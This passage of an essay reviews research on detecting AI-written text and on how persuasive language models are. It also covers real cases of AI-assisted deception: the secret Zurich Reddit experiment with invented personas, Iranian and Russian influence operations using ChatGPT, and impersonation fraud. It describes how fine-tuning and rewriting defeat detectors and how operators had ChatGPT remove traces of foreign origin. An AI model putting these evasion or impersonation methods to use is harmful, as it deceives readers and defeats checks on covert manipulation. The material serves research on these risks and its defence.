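A reader who can't tell whether a particular person wrote a text might still notice that a machine did, but early research found that most people were bad at this. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked people whether short self-descriptions were written by a person or a language model. Participants took first-person pronouns and words about family as signs of a human author, but both were just as common in the model's texts. A model could exploit these assumptions to produce texts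 that participants judged to be human more often than texts people had written.

Those texts came from models older than ChatGPT, and some readers have since had a lot of practice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people read non-fiction articles, half of them by models and half from publications such as the *New York Times*. Four people who didn't use models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. They did little better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

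Five people who often wrote with AI did far better, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. On the same articles, they caught 93% of the machine texts on average and wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones. Across all 300 articles in the study, their majority vote was wrong only once.

The two groups relied on different signs. People without experience suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and thought humans made fewer grammatical errors than machines. The experienced users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed that human journalists repeat "says", where models use alternatives such as "notes" and "explains".

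Even an experienced reader can fail when a new model appears. One of the five relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, and caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. This weakness didn't show in the majority vote because the other four rarely made the same mistake. An editor who relies on one experienced colleague is therefore less protected than the group's near-perfect result suggests.

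Professional readers fall somewhere in between. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers rated how likely it was that AI had written each essay. Given one human essay and one AI essay, they would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The researchers treated classifications by the AI detector GPTZero as the correct answers, so any errors it made would affect this figure.

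### Detectors and their false alarms

Software is now much better than most people at telling machine text from human text when nobody has tried to disguise it. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human texts and 200 machine texts without an error. But even with no false alarms in 200 human texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.5%, which would be too high for a university that checks thousands of essays.

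Larger tests have found much lower false-alarm rates. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications, about half of them from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. It flagged virtually none of the essays from that earlier half. The researchers also did not find more false alarms for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test, which differs from the bias against non-native speakers that Mikros reports. The rate was low partly because they counted an essay only when GPTZero was highly confident that AI had written most of it, and such a strict threshold also misses more machine text.

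General-purpose models have caught up with specialised detectors of AI text. In May 2026, many people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. By December, Desai and colleagues had shown that a general-purpose model with a simple prompt worked about as well as Pangram, a specialised detector. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of entirely AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer. Models as recent as GPT-5.2 had done much worse, with 75% accuracy on a smaller sample where Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%.

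The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a detector flags machine-written articles than human-written ones. For an inexperienced reader it is about 1.1 (57% divided by 52%), so if a machine wrote one article in ten, the reader's suspicion raises the chance that an article is machine-written from 10% to only 11%. For the average experienced user the ratio is 23, which raises the chance to 72%. Gemini's figures give a ratio of about 9,700 and a chance of 99.9%. That ratio is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm, but even if the true false-alarm rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be about 99%.

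Mixed authorship is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI prose. Some of the collections that Desai and colleagues used count human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram requires more editing than that to label a text as AI-assisted. Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose 81% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written, rewritten or polished the prose, compared with 97% when AI had done everything.

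The same models can also identify whether the ideas in a text came from a person or AI. Some of the texts were stories that people had written in their own words from a model's outline. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the prose to a person in all of these and the ideas to AI in 98%. These results come from a small sample of stories, and the origin of an argument or an apology may be harder to trace.

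All these success rates fall when someone tries to avoid detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that deliberate rewriting removed most of the high scores Pangram had given AI texts. Fine-tuning can have the same effect even when no one is trying to avoid detection. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram caught 97% of the prompted imitations but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. Neither detector was trained to catch fine-tuned imitations, and newer versions may do better.

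Pangram classified 97% of the fine-tuned passages and all of the human ones as human, a likelihood ratio of 0.97, so a publisher would learn almost nothing from that result about whether a text came from a fine-tuned model. A publisher who began with even odds that a manuscript came from such a model would still put the chance at 49%.

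## Whether people are persuaded by style or by information

A message can pass as the work of a human, or even of a particular writer, without changing anyone's mind. Writing well doesn't seem to make models more persuasive than people overall. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined earlier experiments that compared models with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Results varied between the experiments, and the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together accounted for about 82% of the variation. That figure comes from a small number of studies, but it suggests that models persuade better than people under some conditions and worse under others.

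### Eight ways to argue

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published the three largest experiments on what makes a model persuasive, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

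The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and in the information prompt, they told it to present a lot of facts and evidence. Three other prompts called for personal stories, evidence that other people agreed, and techniques from debates in Parliament, respectively. For moral reframing, the model had to link the policy to the listener's own values. For deep canvassing, a method campaigners developed for doorstep conversations, it had to draw out the listener's views before arguing. The last prompt described all these strategies and let the model choose among them.

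The information prompt had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain one. When the researchers compared the two directly, the gap was 2.29 points. The next-best prompt beat the plain one by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain prompt. A conversation had at most ten turns, so a model that used several of them to listen may have had too few left to make its case. Giving the model personal details about the listener added only 0.43 points.

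To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation (its claim density). Its counts for a sample of messages correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. A newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had already trained as assistants.

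### Debaters, canvassers and a speed limit

In their 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues matched people with either a model or a human in a text chat, without telling them which. The models all used the information prompt. The human persuaders included the 87 best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers, 56 competitive debaters (four of them world champions), and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

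| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

43 of the debaters came back for the coaching and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could open any of their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Their average effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

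The researchers then slowed the AI down. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Limiting the delay was easy, but models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the length they asked for each day:

next target = (desired average − share of data collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

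Suppose the desired average is 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data. The target for the remaining 60% is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. If the model meets that target, the overall average will be 51.

When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. This limited version did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI, so the AI's lead depended on how much it could write. However, a short message leaves less room for style as well as for information. A story, for example, needs a few sentences of setting before anything happens.

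### How much claim density explains

The speed limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, some by humans and some by models, and found that claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. In a separate analysis that included both claims and words, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion than words were.

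In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. This is weaker evidence than the 2025 comparison of prompts, because the persuaders chose their own approach. Some may have turned to stories only when facts weren't persuading the listener.

The experiments provide good evidence that giving people more information persuades them more, since the researchers assigned both the prompts and the speed limit at random. They don't show that the claims themselves were what persuaded people. A prompt that asks for facts may also produce longer messages and a more expert tone. The speed limit lowered listeners' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points each. But it also lowered their ratings of how understood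 they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation by 6 or 7 points, and made the AI seem more human. Any of these changes could have affected persuasion.

The correlation has the same problem. Each of its 13 points is an average for a whole group, and anything else that rose with claims, such as an impression of expertise, would fit the line about as well.

Some of the studies' own figures also suggest that claims are only part of the explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, so they went from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed-down AI made 12 but was no more persuasive. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better claims or responding more closely to what the listener said.

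A 2025 result points in the same direction. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind the most, then had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. For open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. The rest must have come from something else about the chosen replies, possibly their wording, their relevance or the quality of their claims.

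False claims don't seem to explain why the persuasive models succeeded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy didn't seem to help either. In the 2026 study, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (an R² of 0.75).

### When the information prompt adds nothing

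Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same information prompt and got a different result. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, four models argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents, or against a $15 minimum wage. The models raised the share of people who took their side on immigration by 19.6 percentage points with the information prompt and 21.0 with a plain prompt. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.9 and 13.3 points. Both differences between the prompts could be due to chance.

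The average combines very different results for individual models. The information prompt cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the other three models did slightly better with it. After a second experiment with newer models, Chen and colleagues concluded that the prompt helps Claude and Grok but substantially weakens GPT. They tested only two issues, compared with 707 in the British study, so the result may depend on the subject. Still, such a clear drop for a leading model is evidence against a rule that more information always persuades more.

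The prompt might add little because models already argue this way. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied how models respond when nobody asks them to persuade. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general questions into opening questions, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. For comparison, some conversations included an instruction to persuade. One of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the persuasion techniques in each reply.

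When the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies still contained at least one persuasive technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of replies, compared with 22.6% of popular human comments on the same posts. The human commenters appealed more often to negative emotions and personal experience. On mental health, the models shifted to encouragement, which appeared in 53.1% of replies. When told to persuade, the models appealed to logic even more often and invited reflection far less often, in under 4% of replies, down from about 21%.

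The near-total figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of techniques includes giving reasons and offering encouragement, which any useful answer to a worried person will probably do. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that a technique's presence doesn't show that a reply persuades. Their users were also simulated, so the audit couldn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed. It does show that models tend to give reasons and evidence by default, so in experiments that compare an information prompt with a plain one, the replies may differ only slightly in how much information they contain.

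### Confident and persuasive wording

An earlier study found that a feature of style did help explain a model's success. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz with two answers to each question while a partner tried to talk them into one of them. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Participants gave the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. When that answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%.

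Claude used more maximizers (words such as "totally" and "completely" that claim the extreme of a scale) than people did, a difference in density of 0.15 on the study's scale. Compliance rose 10.4 points with each unit of density. The researchers multiplied these two numbers to estimate that maximizers accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead, or roughly a fifth. Boosters, which are weaker intensifiers such as "deeply", and hedges such as "maybe" explained none of the lead.

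The study did not assign maximizers to messages at random, so something else that occurred alongside them may have persuaded people. Claude's messages were also about five times as long as the human ones. DeepSeek's model used maximizers even more than Claude did and was less persuasive. Liu and colleagues mention that there may be a hidden cause and that their method counted words without considering context.

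In the 2026 contest with debaters, conviction did not explain the AI's lead. The AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for all three did not shrink its advantage. The two findings are compatible if confidence matters more in some situations than in others. A quiz question has a right answer that the listener may not know, and a partner who sounds certain may well know it. Someone who already has an opinion on immigration has less reason to defer to a stranger who sounds certain.

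Even in the quiz, Claude's advantage over the humans started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question. After participants confidently rejected a wrong answer that Claude argued for, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, while rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer had no such effect.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the style. The 320 participants read facts about a person, such as a student's study time and health, and predicted an outcome, such as whether the student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation of it in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. The predictions were the same in every condition, and the explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty.

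The wording made no reliable difference to how often people decided correctly. But accuracy is a poor measure of persuasion here, because someone persuaded to follow one more correct prediction and one more wrong one is just as accurate as before. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been correct. That feedback, which they wouldn't get in a political argument, gave them a reason to discount persuasive wording. Marusich and colleagues add that their most persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the explanations differed in more than style.

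### Emotion and bad arguments

Emotional wording can make an argument harder to judge without making it much more convincing. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, started with 200 short arguments, each with a known logical flaw, such as generalising from too few cases or attacking the opponent. Four models rewrote them to appeal to an emotion while keeping the same reasoning, by adding a personal story or vivid image or swapping in loaded words. This produced 800 new versions. Three people judged each argument, naming any flaw they saw and rating how convincing the argument was.

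The judges were worse at identifying the type of flaw in the emotional versions. Their F1 score, which combines how many flaws of each type they caught and how often their labels were right, fell 14.5%, from 0.563 to about 0.48. They also called slightly fewer arguments flawed, 86% instead of 91%. But the emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, because most of the arguments were too weak to convince people in any wording.

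Loaded words lowered the judges' scores the most, although they changed the text least. Stories and images mostly added a sentence and left the original argument intact, so the flaw was still easy to see. Loaded words alter the argument itself. In one example, a model changed a claim that people who "don't like" K-pop are racist into one about people who "hate" K-pop, which is angrier but also describes a different group of people. Human annotators had earlier found that the models preserved the flawed reasoning in 89% of a sample of rewrites, so some of the drop in scores may come from changes in content.

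The judges identified flaws best when they reported enjoyment (0.528) and worst when they reported fear (0.283) or sadness (0.337), compared with 0.437 when they reported no particular emotion. They also rated arguments as more convincing when they reported any of these three emotions. However, the researchers didn't control which emotion a judge felt, and people often missed the one the model had intended. An argument that frightens people may also differ in subject from one that amuses them. Because the study included no sound arguments, it can't show whether emotion makes people worse at telling good reasoning from bad or just less inclined to object.

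These results don't contradict the experiments on political opinion, because a listener can miss a flaw and still not change their mind. But the results do suggest that emotion may work alongside information by making people less likely to notice when the information doesn't support the conclusion.

Stories may also work better when the person being persuaded tells them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either debate a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a fixed statement. Participants' opinions barely changed. When a participant or the chatbot did change position, it was most often in an exchange where the participant had told a personal story. People who were already wavering may have been more willing to talk about themselves, so this doesn't show that the stories caused the change.

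### Opinions and actions

The clearest evidence against a simple information view comes from experiments that asked people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, talking to a model raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points over a control conversation.

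That experiment compared eight strategies. The information prompt was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at producing signatures, where its effect was 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act had an effect of 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones had an effect of 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies had the largest effect, at 23.7 points.

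Across these eight strategies, the effects on opinion and on signing were barely correlated (0.18), but with only eight points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The first experiment provides stronger evidence. Across its 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the amount people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the change in their opinions but at −0.15 with the effect on signing. That difference is too large to be explained by the small number of conditions.

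Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising supporters are different tasks. The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the cause, and the effects on signing among those who already did. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament doesn't need more facts about warheads, but may need encouragement to sign. Even so, the information prompt produced most of the effect of the best strategy. The choice of strategy mattered less for signatures than for opinions, on which some strategies had no detectable effect.

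Some kinds of facts may still help. In the last part of the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers ask them to give some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

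Claude's prompt told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which differs from giving general facts about the issue. But the experiment tested no other prompt for comparison, so these facts may not be why Claude succeeded. Listeners rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including emotion and a sense of commitment.

### Arguing back, labels and the passage of time

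The AI persuader wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that its long, fast messages may have given people less chance to evaluate its claims and argue back than the shorter, slower human messages did. If so, some of the advantage they attribute to information would come from people resisting less. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, so the results can't show whether people argue back less when they believe they are.

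Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, so if this explanation is right, the AI's effect should fade faster than the human persuaders'. The researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans', so the AI's effect did not fade faster. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

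Because of this decay, a single conversation is much less powerful than the immediate results suggest. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, so perhaps most of the loss comes early. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would keep an opinion from returning to where it started.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that earlier research had not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Liu and colleagues cite a study in Hebrew in which models were as persuasive as humans even though people knew they were talking to AI. However, Marusich and colleagues cite several studies in which disclosure reduced trust.

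Khadpe and colleagues found that a label made the sender of an apology seem less warm. But an apology depends on what readers think of the sender much more than a list of reasons for a higher minimum wage does, so someone may trust the writer of such a list less after seeing the label and still find the reasons good. This fits the information view, at least for arguments about policy between strangers.

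### An experiment that would separate style from content

Researchers could vary the style while keeping the claims identical by splitting the work between two models. The first would draft each reply using only claims from a list that fact-checkers had approved, with the number of claims set at random, say 5 or 25 per conversation. The second would rewrite the draft in a randomly chosen style, such as plain, warm or emphatic. A checking program would compare the two versions and reject any rewrite that adds, drops or strengthens a claim, as changing "don't like" to "hate" does. The listener could still ask questions and get relevant answers, which a fixed script would not allow.

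The experiment would also have to separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of length. Some of the conversations with 5 claims should be made as long as those with 25 by restating the same points. If these padded conversations persuaded no better than short ones with the same 5 claims, length alone would not be persuasive. If they persuaded nearly as well as the conversations with 25 claims, people would be responding mostly to length or to an impression of thoroughness. All replies should arrive after the same delay, so that listeners have equal time to object.

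Researchers should measure an action as well as an opinion, since the two may respond to different appeals, and ask again months later. They would need a lot of participants, because an effect of style could easily be smaller than a point. The comparisons between AI and expert humans had about 1,000 conversations for each group of humans and a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many conversations.

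Even this design could not completely separate style from information, because some facts are emotional however plainly a model states them. People can check a claim that a child died while waiting for an ambulance, and it will move them more than the average waiting time will. Researchers could have other people rate the emotional force of each claim beforehand, then assign moving and dry claims at random. They could then compare the effect of an emotional fact with that of an ordinary fact stated emotionally.

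## Imitated voices in campaigns, fraud and online debate

Everyone in the persuasion experiments had agreed to take part, but people outside a study have not, and a writer who wants their attention can lie about who is speaking. In several recent cases, people used a model largely to sound like somebody they were not. They got articles into real publications and prompted official denials, but nobody has shown that they changed many people's opinions.

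### An unannounced test on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit discussion forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts. The Express Tribune reported a total of more than 1,700 comments (*University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*). The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, as Willison noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). Some accounts claimed to belong to people who did not exist, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

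The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes their email, in which they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study as too important not to do. By then, Reddit's spam filters had caught 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Reddit had shadowbanned them, hiding their posts from other users without telling the account holder. Spam filters usually react to how an account behaves, so this probably doesn't mean that the software had recognised the prose as AI-generated.

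The team's draft paper reported that the comments earned "deltas", which posters award when a comment changes their view, at three to six times the rate of human commenters. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Even if the figure is right, a delta doesn't show whether the argument or the invented life story changed the poster's mind. The result also may not apply to political campaigns, because the posters had asked strangers to argue with them and few voters do.

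The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators objected to the method rather than the subject, and pointed out that OpenAI had run an acceptable study on an offline archive of the forum. Using an archive avoids deceiving people, but it can't show how they respond to a stranger whose story they believe.

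### Journalists who did not exist

In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had closed accounts belonging to two covert campaigns, one Iranian and one Russian. The Iranian operators invented seven freelance journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles and prepare the pitches. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), one of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, had an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper.

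They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The articles often drew few comments or reactions, as did the batches of social media comments that the operators posted separately. The American site Daily Kos told NPR for *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that Hoskins's posts appeared in a section where anyone can publish without review, so those posts had not fooled an editor.

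### A think tank with real employees

The Russian campaign ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was invented. Its local researchers were real people who produced most of its published material, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians.

The operators also used AI to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. In Peru, by their own account, the operators posed as a regional education authority and got schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported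 that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's professed supporters from entering Poland.

Most of the operators' work with ChatGPT was paperwork. They used it to write reports to their superiors. Some of these covered wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the operators controlled the centre. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. The reports are poor evidence of success, because the operators took credit for some events they had not caused. OpenAI therefore also looked for fact-checks and official denials.

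OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6. It gave the Russian one a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, while few earlier campaigns had scored above 2, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026). The scale measures how far a message spreads, not how many people believe it. Bolivian officials took the rumour seriously enough to deny it, but their denial may also have spread the story to people who had never heard the recording.

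Readers can expose a false identity by checking how the person behaves and whether they have a history online. In April 2026, a supposed reporter called Michael Chen emailed Encode, an American advocacy group, for comment on an AI bill. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* lists several warning signs, including that Chen offered only a written exchange, sent the article's title in advance, and had no visible connection to his publication online. Such checks work even when the English is flawless, and they may matter more now because a model can remove clues in the text that an investigator might once have used. In a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, users told ChatGPT to remove signs of their Russian origin from English text, as Kurs reported in *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT accounts linked to Russia for covert influence campaign*.

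### Messages from a manager, a relative or a lover

Fraud is the clearest case in which a voice matters more than an argument. The best-known example of an impersonated manager relied only partly on writing. In early 2024, according to Hong Kong police, an employee of a company later named as Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret payment that claimed to be from its finance chief. The employee suspected a trick, but a video call with faked versions of the finance chief and other colleagues removed the doubt. The employee sent about HK$200 million ($25 million) and discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

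In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI reported a scam in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some messages by prompting ChatGPT themselves and left others to an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the accounts, but the bans don't show how many men paid or whether they would have paid a human swindler just as much. The personas were invented strangers, so the scam is little evidence of whether a model can copy a person the victim knows.

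There seems to be no reliable count of frauds in which a model wrote the message from a supposed son or boss. Banks and police may learn that someone paid a false relative without learning who or what wrote the text. Models have had weak results imitating ordinary people's emails, but this is only limited reassurance. The tests used whole reviews, emails or posts, and a short request for help gives a worried parent much less style to judge.

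### Why large effects have not appeared

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that language models persuade people in experiments but sees scarce attention as the main obstacle. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the text costs very little, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so the saving is only a quarter to a half.

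Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, 1.7% of whom replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% talked with it for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, that would mean 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if the chatbot won over one in ten of the people who had long conversations, it would gain 17 to 34 votes from them. Most of a single conversation's effect also fades within months, so a campaign that starts early would have to win the same people's attention repeatedly.

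He also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it from Republicans, who then did worse than their polls. If the ads had won many late converts, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls. This is weaker evidence than the text messages. An ad may use AI only to make pictures cheaply, in which case its results don't show how well a model argues. Polls also already include anyone whom an ad persuaded before the pollster called. And the polls missed by about four points in key races, for whatever reason, which could easily hide a one-point effect in the other direction.

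On foreign campaigns, Tadepalli relied on OpenAI's first report, from 2024, in which none of five operations scored above 2. That part of his case was already out of date when he published, because OpenAI had since scored one operation 4 and another 5. The general pattern still supports him. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes AI-assisted operations that post large amounts of low-quality material and get almost no response. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, adds that most people follow little political news and probably still will, however much of it AI produces.

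However, a campaign's reach can depend partly on its writing skill. In 2024, Ben Nimmo, who investigates these campaigns for OpenAI, argued in remarks carried by LAist that AI doesn't solve the problem of getting material in front of people in a credible way. The false journalists partly solved it because they needed to convince only a few editors, whose publications then supplied the readers. Linvill thinks an Iranian operation would have found it much harder a few years ago to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept. Writing convincing foreign-affairs commentary can therefore gain a campaign some readers, even if it doesn't persuade them.

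### What may be hidden, and what needs no change of mind

Covert persuasion is hard to count because it works best when nobody notices it. The Zurich team admitted what it had done, and the Russian operators left their office reports on OpenAI's servers. A group that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would leave no such record. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, written for the research organisation Forethought, says it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive present systems are. Linch also defines persuasion far more broadly than Tadepalli does, including deception, relationship-building and capturing attention.

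A hidden campaign that swayed millions of voters would still show up in votes or opinions, even if nobody could identify its messages. Large secret effects therefore seem unlikely so far, but small effects, or large effects on a few important people, would be easy to miss.

Impersonation can also do harm without changing any opinion. The Peruvian schools only had to believe that the education authority had written to them, whatever they thought about Ukraine. The Arup employee acted on a false belief about who was on the call. On Reddit, people discussed sexual assault with an account falsely presented as a survivor's, and they were deceived even if their opinions didn't change. Simon deals with this by separating persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. His argument that attention limits persuasion is a good reason to expect AI to swing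 few elections. It is much less reassuring about fraud, because a swindler can profit even if only one target in a thousand replies.

### Data that would settle more of it

The most useful evidence on elections would still be a randomised trial within a real campaign. To study covert campaigns, researchers would need platforms to record who saw a message before its removal. Researchers could then compare those people with similar people who happened not to see it, though the two groups might differ in other ways.

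Researchers could also estimate how many false writers nobody has caught, using a method that biologists use to count animals. It needs two separate searches:

estimated total = (number the first search finds × number the second finds) ÷ number that both find

Suppose AI companies identify 30 false journalists in a group of publications, and an audit of every contributor's identity on a sample of days finds 20. If six names are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 6, or 100. The two searches found 44 people between them, so they missed an estimated 56. The estimate assumes the searches are independent. If both tend to catch careless operators, the real total is higher.

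Banks could ask each fraud victim who the sender claimed to be and whether text, a voice or a video made the claim believable. They should also keep the messages for investigators to examine. Comparing losses per attempt before and after scammers adopted AI would be even better, but that requires records of failed attempts, which people rarely report.

### Labelling under the EU's AI Act

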